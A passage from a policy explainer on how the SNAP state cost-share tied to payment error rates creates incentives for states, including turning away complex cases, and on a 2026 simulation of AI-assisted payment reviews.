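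### How payment errors will affect SNAP

The same law makes SNAP more expensive for states. The federal government used to pay for all the benefits and about half the cost of running the programme. Since October 1, 2026, states have had to pay 75% of the running costs, so the same telephone staff cost them about 50% more. In California, where counties run SNAP, much of this added cost falls on the county offices that decide claims, according to the California State Association of Counties' *Senate Agriculture Committee Fails to Advance Farm Bill Amid SNAP Dispute*.

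Under current law, most states must also pay part of the benefits starting October 1, 2027. Their share depends on the payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by total benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture (2026). The table combines the schedule in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) with a count of states by Brookings, a think tank.

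| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this band in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | None at first | 6 and Washington, DC |

For the first year, states can use their 2026 error rate instead if it is lower. States with the highest rates get at least one more year before they pay, so a state can be better off with a rate of 13.4% than with 10.5%.

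These dates may change. On December 6, 2026, leaders of the congressional agriculture committees published a farm bill that would postpone when states start paying a share of benefits to fiscal year 2030, which starts in October 2029 (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). Congress has not passed the bill.

Supporters of the new rule argue that states had too little reason to be careful while the federal government paid for their mistakes. Turman (2026) opposes delaying the rule because states with high error rates would keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits, in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. The conservative House Freedom Caucus makes a similar objection, according to the Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*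 (2026). Errors also affect claimants, since overpayments can leave them in debt and underpayments can leave them short of food.

The error rate doesn't count people whom a state wrongly refuses, so a state can lower it by turning away complicated cases. Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits with $70 million in errors, a rate of 7%. Households with irregular wages receive $100 million of the benefits and account for $20 million of the errors. If the state demands so many payslips that all these households drop out, its errors fall to $50 million on $900 million in benefits, or 5.6%. The state then avoids paying a 5% share of the benefits, about $50 million, while many people who qualify get nothing.

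Something like this may already be happening. Lawmakers in 35 states introduced roughly 100 bills in 2026 in response to the law's SNAP changes, and many would make it harder for eligible people to get help. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) reports that average participation in 2026 was on course to be about 4.5 million lower than in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast a fall of 2.8 million. The think tank, which opposes the law, believes extra state paperwork is the most likely reason for the difference. It notes that about 2 million of the people who have lost SNAP are children, whom the new eligibility limits did not target. Still, some parents who lost their own eligibility may have stopped claiming for their children, or the forecast may have underestimated the effect of the new limits.

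Chance also affects what a state pays, because officials estimate its error rate from a sample of cases. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) find that states' costs will swing considerably from year to year through chance alone. A state whose true rate is 5.8% may therefore want a much lower one to be safe, which gives it a reason to keep adding checks.

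### A simulation of AI checks on SNAP payments

AI might help states reduce errors without asking every claimant for more documents. In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a second check on each case after an official has worked out the benefit but before the state pays it. Staff don't have time to check everything, so the study compared three ways to direct their work:

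- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones.
- A language model reads the case files and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip.
- Reviewers check the AI's flags in order of risk, then search other risky cases.

In the simulation, which used federal records for 2024, 27 states (counting Washington, DC) had error rates of at least 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. In states where both the combined method and risk scores alone achieved this, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

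Chohlas-Wood used errors that auditors had already found, rather than having AI read real case files, and assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the paperwork. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that one flag in five would be false. Checking a flag would take five minutes and fix a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case, such as earned income, would take ten minutes and succeed half the time.

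Much of the cost advantage comes from these assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer could check 12 flags and fix about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). If she instead spent the hour searching six parts of cases, and one in five contained an error, she would fix 0.6 (6 × 0.2 × 0.5). The assumed search times may be too long, because reviewers in one state checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes. The combined method remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but the cost estimates exclude building the AI. The error rates in the records are also a few percentage points below most states' official rates, which makes the 6% target easier to reach.

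The simulation omits wrongly refused claimants because the records cover only households that receive SNAP. If an office loses a woman's payslip and refuses her claim, the simulation can't count the mistake or show whether AI would have caught it. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this and warns that the checks could delay approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents.

In the simulation, a false flag takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time. A real office might also send the claimant a letter asking for another payslip. If she misses the letter and the state refuses her claim, the refusal does not raise the state's error rate. But the same tool could increase her benefit by flagging that an official had ignored the rent she reported.

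A state could also use the tool to check procedural denials before sending them. AI could search the file for the supposedly missing document, and an official could call the applicant if it wasn't there. This would not improve the state's payment error rate, so under the 2025 law the state would have little financial reason to pay for it.
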